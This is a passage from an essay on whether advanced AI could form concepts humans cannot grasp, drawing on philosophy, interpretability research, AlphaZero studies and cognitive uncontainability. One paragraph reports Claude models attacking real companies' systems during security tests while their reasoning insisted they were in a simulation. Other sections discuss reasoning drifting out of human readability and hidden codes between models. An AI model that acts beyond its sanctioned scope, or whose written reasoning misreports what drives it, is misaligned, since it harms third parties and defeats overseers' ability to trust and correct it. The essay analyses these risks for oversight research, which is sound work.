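Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of closure. Humans are representationally closed to a property if they can never produce the true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. For example, mathematicians can calculate how many edges a tesseract (the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube) has, but they cannot picture it as they picture a cube. Similarly, quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, but physicists still find it baffling that a particle can be in two places at once.

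In his later work, McGinn relies largely on the evidence that people become confused when they think about consciousness. This supports at most psychological closure, and people could still reach the theory with the help of mathematics. This reply is less effective against the argument about bats, which doesn't depend on anyone feeling confused. One could respond to that argument that a theory of an experience doesn't have to convey what the experience is like, just as a theory of digestion doesn't have to digest anything.

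Boudry and colleagues also doubt that McGinn's position is as modest as it sounds. To show that humans can never explain consciousness, he needs to know a good deal about consciousness, human minds, and why the two do not match. Someone who claims only that humans cannot reach some concept doesn't need this knowledge. They cannot give an example, but that is weak evidence against the claim, because anyone who could fully explain the concept would already have it.

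### Untranslatable thoughts

Donald Davidson thought the idea of a radically different set of concepts made no sense. His argument, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), goes roughly as follows:

1. Creatures with a radically different set of concepts would have a language that humans could not translate.
2. To have evidence that a creature's noises are a language, humans must be able to interpret many of them as expressing beliefs.
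3. To interpret them, humans must assume that most of those beliefs are true by human standards.
4. If no such interpretation works, humans have no reason to think that the noises are a language at all.

Davidson also rejected the idea that a language could be partly untranslatable. He thought people can identify a disagreement only against a background of agreement. When someone's words remain puzzling, there is no sharp line between saying that they have a different concept and saying that they have different beliefs.

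This argument is most effective against something like the alien ocean in *Solaris*. A machine that contained the human mind could talk to people about nearly anything, and they would agree on enough for people to notice where explanation broke down. People could also have evidence besides conversation. If the machine sorted patients into groups that no doctor could make sense of, and each group responded to a different drug, the doctors would have good reason to think that the groups reflected real differences between patients.

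Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose mental age never goes beyond nine. Their language can be similar enough to ordinary speech for other people to translate it, but they can never understand Gödel's theorem or the general theory of relativity. Nagel then supposes that nobody else exists. If one of these people wonders whether there are truths that none of them could ever understand, the answer is still yes, and a friend who insisted that the idea made no sense would be mistaken.

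Nagel then imagines beings who can understand more than ordinary adults, just as ordinary adults can understand more than the permanent nine-year-olds. These beings could truthfully say that there are things ordinary adults cannot conceive. This would still be true if the beings did not exist, because their existence does not affect what adults can conceive.

Nagel's example makes a strong case that a concept could be unreachable in principle even if nobody can say what it is. It is weaker evidence that any concept is unreachable for ordinary adults, because Nagel only supposes that adults could have such superiors, and a critic may think that adults have passed a threshold that his nine-year-olds have not.

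### Language and mathematics

Wolpert is suspicious of the tools people use to think as well as of their brains. Every statement in human mathematics, such as "1 + 1 = 2", is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Every proof is a finite sequence of such statements, and physicists state their theories in the same form. Human language also has this form, and Wolpert thinks it developed for purposes like chatting around a campfire after a hunt.

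He asks whether this form suits all of reality by lucky coincidence, or whether people just can't conceive of the parts it doesn't suit. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might also think it had exactly the right tool.

Wolpert considers, as possible alternatives, proofs with infinitely many steps and statements made of a continuous range of symbols instead of a list. Logicians already study some infinitely long sentences, but in papers of finite length. Wolpert thinks such papers only refer to infinite structures without letting us grasp them.

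Wolpert is interested in concepts that people could not even describe. He distinguishes these from facts that people can conceive of but will never know, such as how many cells a particular dinosaur had. He also distinguishes them from limits that people can understand and describe, such as Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He acknowledges that his own essay is a finite string of symbols, so by its own argument it may leave something out.

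The match between mathematics and language might reflect a limit on human thought, as Wolpert suspects, or it might exist because finite strings of symbols are extremely versatile. People have used them to describe curved space, infinite sets and quantum mechanics, which early humans never discussed. Wolpert's argument is a reason to take the possibility of unreachable concepts seriously, but it is not strong evidence that they exist.

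It also does little to support strict containment, because digital computers store and process finite strings too. If such strings cannot represent some part of reality, a superintelligence running on an ordinary computer would presumably miss that part as well.

The same problem affects another of Wolpert's arguments, which concerns a hierarchy of ever more powerful computers. No ordinary computer can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Theorists imagine adding an oracle, a device that always answers this question correctly. The improved machine still cannot answer some questions, so it would need a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A mind higher in this hierarchy could solve problems that a lower one could not solve with any amount of effort. But nobody has built an oracle, and without one a superintelligence is at the same level of the hierarchy as a person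 with unlimited time and paper.

Wolpert still expects artificial or engineered minds to be able to conceive of more than humans can, probably within 50 to 100 years. One reason is that their designers could avoid some accidents of evolution that have constrained human brains. His guess is reasonable, but it does not follow from his argument about symbols.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch holds nearly the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares people to general-purpose computers. A slightly better adding machine can do only slightly more, but a fairly simple machine of the right design can run any program if it has enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks that explanation has a similar threshold, and that humans have crossed it while other animals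 have not. If he is right, a superintelligence could think faster and remember more than people, but in principle tools could make up for both differences, and no concept would be beyond human reach.

On this view, a dog's failure to understand prime numbers is no more worrying than an adding machine's failure to play chess. But the analogy between explanation and computation is incomplete. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that a single machine could do the work of any other machine of the same general type. No one has proved a comparable theorem about explanation, or even agreed on a definition precise enough to state one.

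A simpler argument is that a person with pen and paper could work through a superintelligent program by hand, but someone can follow the steps without understanding them. John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with his "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which somebody who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, this person gives sensible written answers to questions in Chinese without understanding any of them.

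Some critics of Searle reply that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the person in the room still does not understand it. The system might likewise have a superintelligence's concepts while the human doing the calculations learned none of them.

The calculations would also be slow. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or piece of a word. At one operation per second, with no breaks, this would take about 4,400 years. The pen-and-paper argument shows that people could in principle calculate any output of a program, although most outputs would take longer than one lifetime. It doesn't show whether people could understand the concepts involved. Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people could also work out why the program succeeds.

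The history of science offers some evidence, though weak, that there are no limits to what humans can think. Boudry and colleagues quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that people once found it absurd that the Earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill and that solid objects are mostly empty space. Schoolchildren now learn all three. The evidence is weak because a concept that was truly out of reach would not appear in this history as a failure, since nobody would know they had missed it.

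A related view is that a superintelligence would do the same kinds of thinking as humans, only more of it, because it would be better equipped, much as a crane does the same lifting as a person but with heavier loads. When people describe what makes such a system superior, they usually mention faster processing, a larger memory and the ability to copy knowledge instantly between machines.

Extra speed and memory add no concepts by themselves, but they might lead to new ones. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has broadly similar parts, yet humans have many concepts that chimpanzees lack. Whether a further increase would have a similar effect depends on whether Deutsch's threshold exists.

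Defenders of this view sometimes add that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner with enough time, so an answer that nobody could explain to humans would not be intelligent. The first claim fails for Nagel's nine-year-olds, however motivated they are. The second seems to settle the matter by definition. If a machine correctly predicted every large earthquake for a century, it would be odd to call its predictions noise just because no geologist could understand how it made them.

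### Minds extended by tools

Boudry and colleagues make a more cautious case for optimism. They object that pessimists usually discuss a single unaided brain, whereas people find things out with the help of tools and other people. Instruments convert ultraviolet light, which nobody can see, into something visible. Researchers use mathematics and computers to model the Earth's climate, which nobody could do in their head. The scientific community understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single scientist does.

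People can also develop better intuitions about ideas they first reached by calculation. Beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics even for simple results, but experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why. They develop this sense partly by building analogies on earlier ones. Ernest Rutherford, for example, compared the atom to the solar system. The idea that planets orbit the sun had once been hard to accept, and Isaac Newton had explained it by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain.

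For these reasons, Boudry and colleagues expect the limits of knowledge to be more like a swamp than a wall. Progress may become slower and more expensive, but it need never stop. They argue that anyone who claims something is unreachable should show that no possible combination of tools would help, including tools nobody has invented yet.

Their examples show that people can use aids to grasp many concepts that an unaided brain can't, and that groups can manage work too long for one life. But nobody could meet the demand they make of pessimists. Optimists similarly can't show that some combination of tools will always work. Vlerick and Boudry also say that rejecting McGinn's argument does not prove that nothing is beyond human understanding.

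It is also unclear which tools count. If people may use a superintelligence as a tool, they can "reach" any of its concepts by asking it for the answer, which would make the optimistic view true but uninteresting. A stricter test is whether people can apply the concept themselves with the machine switched off, perhaps using ordinary notes and calculators. Physicists pass this test for curved space-time, but the nurse fails it for infection.

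A scientific community may understand something, such as the Higgs boson, that none of its members understands. This raises a similar problem for oversight, because a person who has to approve a machine's decision may not be able to consult the whole community.

### The conjecture that there are no alien concepts

Deutsch's view suggests the conjecture that machines have no alien concepts. On this conjecture, humans could come to grasp every concept that a machine represents and uses, so $M \subseteq H$. This is the reverse of containment, but both could be true. In that case, humans and the machine would have exactly the same concepts available to them and could differ only in speed, memory and skill, so strict containment would be false.

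*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a related conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the causes inside it. The principle holds that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, meaning they handle cases that were not in their training data.

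One argument for this view is that a network must find regularities in its training data to generalise, because one that only memorised the data would fail on new cases. The data have regularities because the world does. A swinging pendulum, for example, produces an endless list of positions, but one equation and a starting point can reproduce them all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think understanding is similar, because a good explanation compresses many observations into something short.

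The strong form of the principle is that humans can understand every algorithm a network uses to generalise, which would rule out alien concepts that help a network handle new cases. A weaker form is only that humans can understand enough of these algorithms for interpretability to be worthwhile. The weaker form is compatible with strict containment, since a network could be mostly intelligible and still use a few concepts that no human could grasp.

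The argument from compression supports the weaker form better than the strong one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note that a zip file is shorter than the document it encodes but no easier to understand. Similarly, a regularity could be simple enough for a network to use but involve a concept that people cannot acquire. They also accept that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans, though humans may still be able to learn them.

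Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the principle is true. This makes the principle a reasonable working assumption for researchers, but it is not evidence that the principle is true. Better evidence would come from looking inside trained models for concepts that people cannot learn.

### Explanations that are too large

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that people will be unable to understand advanced AI systems, but his argument does not depend on concepts that humans cannot grasp. He claims that some of a system's decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people, which he calls unexplainability. He also claims that, for some decisions, people given a fully accurate explanation cannot completely understand it, which he calls incomprehensibility.

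Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan application after weighing 800 facts about the applicant, many of which affect how much the others count. The bank could tell the applicant that the main reason was a missed payment, which is easy to understand but leaves out almost everything. The full calculation would be accurate, but too long for anyone to take in, even if each fact were as ordinary as a postcode or a date of birth.

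The dilemma arises because Yampolskiy requires complete accuracy, and people rarely need that much. A passenger can know why a flight was late without knowing the position of every aircraft. The short explanation to the loan applicant is good enough if it correctly predicts what would have happened without the missed payment, but not if the system would have rejected the application anyway, or if the real reason was a combination of 50 small facts that nobody would think to mention.

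The full calculation is reachable with aids, since a person can use a computer to search it and test what happens when one of the facts changes. An unaided reader could not finish a large enough calculation in one lifetime. Yampolskiy's argument establishes these limits but does not show that any concept lies outside H. It also applies to systems much less capable than a superintelligence, including systems that have only human concepts. For the loan applicant, who may have 30 days to appeal, a calculation that takes 200 years to read is as useless as one that no human could ever understand.

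## Machine concepts with no human counterpart

The philosophical arguments don't settle whether any concept is beyond human reach. Researchers who look inside existing AI systems have found concepts that were new to human experts, and much internal activity that nobody can yet put into words. Neither finding shows that a machine has a concept outside H, because people may still be able to learn what they don't yet understand.

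### How researchers look for concepts

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have three main tools for finding concepts in these activations.

A probe is a small program that learns to predict a label from a model's activations. To look for the concept of a question, researchers might record the activations on a thousand questions and a thousand statements, then train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information that distinguishes questions from statements.

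A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns, usually called features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what the texts have in common.

In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes too. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Andy Arditi and others, who found a single direction in the activations of language models that is associated with refusing requests. Removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more.

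Interventions are important because the other tools can find patterns that the model hardly uses. In experiments on simple artificial languages, Menon and colleagues found features that closely matched a recognisable property of the input but had little effect on the model's computation.

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of, because a person has to supply the labels. Many interventions have the same limitation, because researchers find the direction to intervene on by comparing examples of a concept they chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders are less restricted, but researchers commonly judge them by whether people can name the features. Relying on these methods could therefore lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a model has only concepts that humans already have.

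Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no sign of aliens in such a large universe. A network could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts such as sentiment, location and truth. The bias in their methods would explain this even if models were full of unfamiliar concepts. But one would also expect to find familiar concepts in models that learned mostly from human writing, so the bias is not evidence that unfamiliar ones exist.

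### Xeno-representations

To define what they are looking for, Pierucci and colleagues take all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and remove the ones that people can interpret:

$$X = M \setminus H_M$$

$H_M$ is the part of M that researchers can adequately relate to human concepts, and the members of X are the xeno-representations. The paper writes H for $H_M$, but the subscript helps to distinguish it from the set of all concepts humans can grasp. $H_M \subseteq M$ holds by definition, even for a chess program whose only human concepts are check and checkmate, so it is not evidence that a machine contains human cognition.

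$H_M$ also depends on which concepts people have at the time. In ancient Rome, a machine's concept of voltage would have belonged to X, although voltage was already in H.

A concept that is new to people may still have a human counterpart, because they may be able to build it from concepts they already have. Mermaids don't exist, but anyone who knows what people and fish are can understand the idea of one.

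Researchers can study a representation before they know what it means, because they can pick it out by its position in the network and measure its effects. Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a candidate xeno-representation:

- Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined range of contexts.
- Changing the structure has a reliable effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
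- The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of what it represents, even though the structure itself is stable.

Any large disturbance to a network will change its output, so researchers testing for an effect should compare the candidate with random directions of the same size. They should also look for candidates in one set of data and test them in another, because a search through thousands of structures will turn up some impressive effects by chance.

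All the paper's examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. The simplest makes widely separated words more likely to share a letter, which is odd but easy to describe. A stranger one responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected chord at the end of a musical phrase, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. People might call what these have in common "a broken expectation", but the model could be tracking something more precise.

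The criterion about interpretation is the weakest, because people might fail to interpret a structure even when it involves no concept outside H. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, so a direction that seems meaningless may be a mixture of two ordinary concepts. The structure might also be a single concept that people could learn but haven't yet. The strong form of the explanatory optimism that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss implies that people could learn to understand all the algorithms networks use to generalise. A structure is a good candidate for a concept outside H only if neither explanation holds. The three criteria can't rule these explanations out, so researchers would also have to try hard to teach people the concept.

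### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a model has more possible distinctions than people can describe. It treats the model's possible internal states as an infinite set, which they would be if activations could take any value on a continuous scale:

1. A property is any set of internal states.
2. A description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions can go on one numbered list, with the shortest first.
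3. Each description picks out at most one property, so all the properties that people can describe can go on a numbered list too.
4. No numbered list can include every property of an infinite set of states.
5. Some properties therefore have no description.

The nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no list of properties is complete. Given any list of properties $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ and any endless sequence of different states $z_1, z_2, z_3, \ldots$, we can define a new property D that includes each state $z_n$ exactly when $P_n$ excludes it. D differs from every $P_n$ on the state $z_n$, so D is not on the list.

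The argument is valid, but real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has only a finite number of states. As the paper acknowledges, someone could then describe any property in principle by listing the states it includes. The remaining difference is in the length of the descriptions. A toy network with 40 on/off units has about 1.1 trillion states, and a list of yes/no answers for one property, one per state, would take up about 137 gigabytes. Fewer than one in 500 of the network's properties has a description at least ten bits shorter than that list.

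However, this does not show that a trained model uses any of the properties that are too long to describe, and there is good reason to think it doesn't. The model's program and parameters already describe every distinction it computes, such as "the states in which this unit's output is above 0.7". For the toy network, this description could fit on a page. A property that needed 137 gigabytes to describe would be far too complicated for so small a network to compute. The network therefore can't use most of the properties that are too long for humans to describe.

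Such a description may not help anyone understand what the unit represents. The cardinality argument doesn't address that problem, because it is only about the number of strings of symbols, not whether they mean anything to a reader.

The argument applies equally well to brains. A brain has an enormous number of possible states, so it has far more possible properties than anyone could describe, but nobody concludes that people have concepts no human can grasp. The argument even applies to a thermostat, because if the bend in its metal strip can vary continuously, there are uncountably many sets of possible bends, and almost none of them has a description.

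### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides the best evidence so far about whether people can learn a concept that a machine found first. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. The game itself apparently makes some concepts useful to any strong player, so a machine can arrive at human concepts without learning from humans.

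In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and chess players did not. They picture human and machine knowledge as two partly overlapping sets, so they do not assume that AlphaZero has every human chess concept.

They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through many possible continuations, prefers some and rejects others. Let $z^+$ be the activations at one point in a preferred line of play, and $z^-$ the activations at the same point in a rejected line. The researchers searched for a direction $v$ that satisfied

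$$v \cdot z^+ \geq v \cdot z^-$$

at each point along the two lines, while using as few of the network's units as possible. A direction like this may capture something about why AlphaZero preferred one plan to the other.

This method produces many candidate concepts, so the researchers applied two filters. The first checked whether a concept was teachable, by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and then testing that version on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second checked whether the concept was novel, by comparing how well it could be reconstructed from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in human games. Concepts that AlphaZero's games did not reconstruct better were dropped. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every thousand.

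Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts by working through 36 to 48 puzzles each. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the lines AlphaZero would have played, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

These gains are less precise than they look. If each stage used a third of the puzzles, one puzzle was worth six to eight points, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra correct answer. All four players saw AlphaZero's solutions, so nobody knows how much they would have improved through practice alone. They may also have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of the specific concepts. Still, these players are among the best in the world, and it is impressive that any of them improved so much after so few examples.

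The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes what the grandmasters learned as "machine-unique knowledge", but it was unique to the machine only until somebody taught it. If the grandmasters learned these concepts, the concepts were already in H. The study could not have found a concept outside H, because it kept only concepts that passed a teachability test.

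The failure of 97.6% in that test is little evidence that they are alien concepts, because the student was a neural network and the test didn't measure what people can learn. Many of the rejected directions may also be arbitrary patterns that AlphaZero never uses as concepts.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They recovered human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50–65% from its deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards "alien representations". The drop shows that the deeper layers encode these human concepts less clearly, but not what they encode instead. The deeper layers may no longer need a general assessment of the centre because the network is about to choose a move.

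### Putting a language model's activity into words

Language models allow a more direct approach, because researchers can ask which words a pattern of activations would lead the model to produce. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the activations in a middle layer would affect the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later points. Averaged over a thousand texts, the effect is

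$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying a list of activations by $J_\ell$, and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing a word, gives a ranking of the words those activations tend to make the model say. The average matters because it picks out what the model is generally disposed to say, regardless of the particular text.

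The lens often shows words that appear in neither the input nor the output. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As the model counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other tests, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and identified a protein's function from its chemical sequence.

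Anthropic's researchers call the patterns built from a few of these word directions the J-space. Claude can use a concept in the J-space for many purposes. For example, Anthropic explains that once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

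Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, but that does not make them alien, since they include information people understand, such as a word's part of speech or the number of characters in a line. Humans also use grammar constantly without being aware of how they do it. The tool can also miss ordinary concepts because it assigns directions only to single items in the model's vocabulary, and many such concepts take several words to express.

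The lens is poorly suited to finding xeno-representations because it always produces a ranking of existing words. If a model had a concept with no human counterpart, the lens would either miss it or list the nearest words, and the list might look reasonable.

Whole sentences can express more than single words can. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives a list of activations $h$ and writes a description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. If its reconstruction is $\hat{h}$ and the average list of activations is $\bar{h}$, the score is

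$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}.$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

Some of the descriptions have been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. But the descriptions also contain false details. If a text mentions a dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who isn't in it. The researchers therefore give more weight to recurring themes than to any single claim.

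The descriptions fail to capture between 20% and 40% of the variation in the activations. This remainder is one place where a concept with no human counterpart could be, but it could also consist of noise, or of ordinary details that would take too many words to list. Its size is a poor guide to its importance, because the patterns in the J-space are small compared with the rest of the model's activity, but the model depends on them for its reasoning.

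A perfect score would not prove that everything in the model has a human meaning. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and text can score well without being readable or meaning what it appears to mean. The two copies could in principle develop a code in which, say, the choice between "big" and "large" carries information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and penalising the writer for drifting too far from normal text. Paraphrasing a description is another check, because it keeps the meaning but should destroy most codes.

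### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning in plain English before they answer, which often helps people find mistakes. Special tools may still be needed, because the written reasoning may leave out part of what produced the answer, even when that part is an ordinary thought.

In one simple example, Claude Opus 4.6 planned a rhyme that did not yet appear in its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit". The researchers then edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the difference into a change in activations and applied that change to the model. About half the time, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

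Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to why a system acted as it did. Pierucci and colleagues discuss Anthropic's 2026 investigation of security tests in which Claude models attacked real companies' systems. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it had reached the real internet. When investigators made it clearer that the targets were real, the attacks didn't reliably stop, so they may not have depended on a belief that the targets were fake. Anthropic revised its first account of the incident and warned against inferring what Claude believed solely from what it wrote.

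The case involves only ordinary concepts, such as "real" and "simulated", so it is not evidence of xeno-representations, as Pierucci and colleagues also point out. But the case does show that a model's fluent English reasoning is weak evidence that the model contains nothing else. A model might also misreport its reasoning, and even an honest model could not translate a concept that has no human equivalent.

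Training may also make written reasoning less readable. Lee, Cho and Kiela trained programs to communicate in human language, then rewarded them only for succeeding at a shared task. The programs' messages remained useful to each other but drifted away from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints. Developers who reward a model only for correct answers could cause a similar drift in its reasoning. But an unfamiliar language can still express familiar concepts, as a doctor's shorthand for a sore throat does.

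### New words for machine concepts

If existing words fit a machine's concepts badly, people could invent new ones, as John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). Some would name machine concepts that people need to learn, and others human concepts that people want to teach to machines. A good word should be general enough to be useful in many situations and precise enough to be informative.

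To test this, they add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One such word makes the model's answers longer, and another makes them more varied. Length and variety are ordinary human concepts, so the experiments show that people can use a new word to control a model, but not that they can learn an unfamiliar concept this way.

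Schut and colleagues also suggest that people may need new language for what machines discover. New words have often helped in science. The word "entropy", for example, let physicists discuss the concept, correct each other and notice it in new places without repeating the definition.

But naming a concept can also hide a failure to understand it. If a machine picked out a group of patients and doctors named it "type K", they could write papers about type K and still understand no more than the nurse with the laboratory's labels. To show that they had learned the concept, they would need to recognise new type K patients by themselves and predict what would follow if such a patient were different in some way.

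### Whether models converge on the same concepts

If different AI systems kept developing the same concepts, those concepts would probably reflect something real and not just the quirks of one network. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" that models do converge in this way as they become more capable. A model trained on text and a model trained on images would develop similar representations of the same underlying reality.

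Gröger, Wen and Brbić tested this after correcting the usual similarity measures for the effect of model size. Pierucci and colleagues report that the correction made the evidence for overall convergence much weaker, but that models still agreed about which things are close neighbours. For example, two models might agree that a cello is one of the things most similar to a violin but disagree about how violins relate to tax law. Gröger and colleagues call their revised view the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

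On the revised view, translating between two systems may be easy within a familiar subject but difficult across subjects. Several of the hypothetical xeno-representations do cross subjects, connecting things that people keep apart, such as chords and legal exceptions. The evidence that models agree is weakest for this kind of large-scale structure.

Many networks may share a feature that people can't understand. Some researchers expect shared features to be especially likely to match activity in human brains, which is plausible because brains also adapted to the real world. But networks could also share a feature that matches nothing people perceive. For example, two networks trained on signals from an electronic nose, which is an array of gas sensors, might both learn to distinguish a pair of vapours that smell identical to people. Both would learn this because the vapours really do differ.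 People might understand the difference through chemistry, but we can't tell whether they can from the fact that both networks learned it.

Models can also agree because many of them learn from largely the same web pages, which may lead them to make the same mistakes. And a concept that only one model has could be easy to understand once somebody explains it.

### Why containment would make teaching easier

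If a system contains every human concept, it can look for the combination of human concepts that comes closest to one of its own. In the earlier example, a nurse sorts patients by fever and cough, and the machine also uses the attribute C. Suppose the nurse's four groups are equal in size, and C is present in 90% of patients with both symptoms, 70% of those with only a fever, 20% of those with only a cough and 5% of those with neither.

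The machine could tell the nurse that C is roughly "has a fever". This rule gives the right answer for about 84% of patients, and no rule using only fever and cough does better. To find it, the machine must represent both fever and C. A machine that shared only the concept of a cough with the nurse could do no better than "has a cough", which is right for about 59%.

The machine could also use the approximation as a starting point for teaching. It could tell the nurse that patients with only a fever are the most common exceptions, show examples, and correct the nurse's guesses. A physics teacher does something similar by comparing voltage to water pressure and then explaining where the comparison fails. Containment cannot bring a concept into H, but it could help people learn many concepts they would never have found alone.

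Humans can learn from a machine that does not contain human cognition. AlphaZero had no language, and nothing suggests that it had every human chess concept, yet the grandmasters seem to have learned from it. However, researchers had to choose the positions, and the players had to work out the idea themselves, which they could do because they already knew chess extremely well. Someone who barely knew the rules would probably have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

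For a concept outside H, the approximation is the best people can get. The nurse could rely on "has a fever" and be right about most patients, but could not identify the 16% for whom this was wrong. The quality of an approximation also varies greatly between concepts. If C were equally common in all four groups, the machine could offer no useful approximation, however well it knew the nurse's concepts.

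## Predicting a system that considers options humans cannot conceive

An overseer who doesn't share a system's concepts may still be able to predict what it will do. Babylonian astronomers used the regular cycles of eclipses to predict them without knowing what caused them. A superintelligence may be harder to predict from past patterns, because it could choose strategies that no person has thought of.

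### Cognitive uncontainability

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. The term comes from *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page on Arbital, which was an online reference work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote most of Arbital's pages on that subject.

In a small enough game, even a very intelligent agent is containable. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw with a person who knows the basic strategy, because people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly too. Chess is too large for people to play perfectly. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of its moves, which Arbital calls "Vingean unpredictability",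 after Vernor Vinge.

An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter than people if it searches among strategies people rarely consider. For example, the program that beats KataGo at Go loses to human amateurs, but it found a strategy that professionals did not use.

In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise that a strategy wins even if they saw it in advance. Arbital gives the example of somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they don't know how a gas's pressure affects its temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. In chess, by contrast, a player who doubts that a short sequence of moves wins can usually try every reply and see that each one ends in checkmate.

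Strong uncontainability does not require any concept outside H. The person in the eleventh century could have learned how an air conditioner works, so a machine with only human concepts could be strongly uncontainable if it made discoveries before people did. Explaining those discoveries would close the gap, but the explanation may come too late for an overseer who has to decide soon.

There are two main arguments that a superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable. The first is that people understand some domains poorly. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and the ways people have found to exploit it have often been surprising. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated twentieth-century technology, even though people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. This argument is weaker than it looks, because those thousand years included an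 enormous number of experiments, and a machine that thinks quickly would still have to wait for some of its experiments to finish.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

People can often predict what a smarter agent will achieve without predicting how. As a program becomes more intelligent, observers may become less sure of its exact actions but more sure of the result. Arbital calls this state "Vingean uncertainty".

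Chess ratings make this precise. In the Elo system, the expected score of a player who is rated $d$ points above the opponent is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

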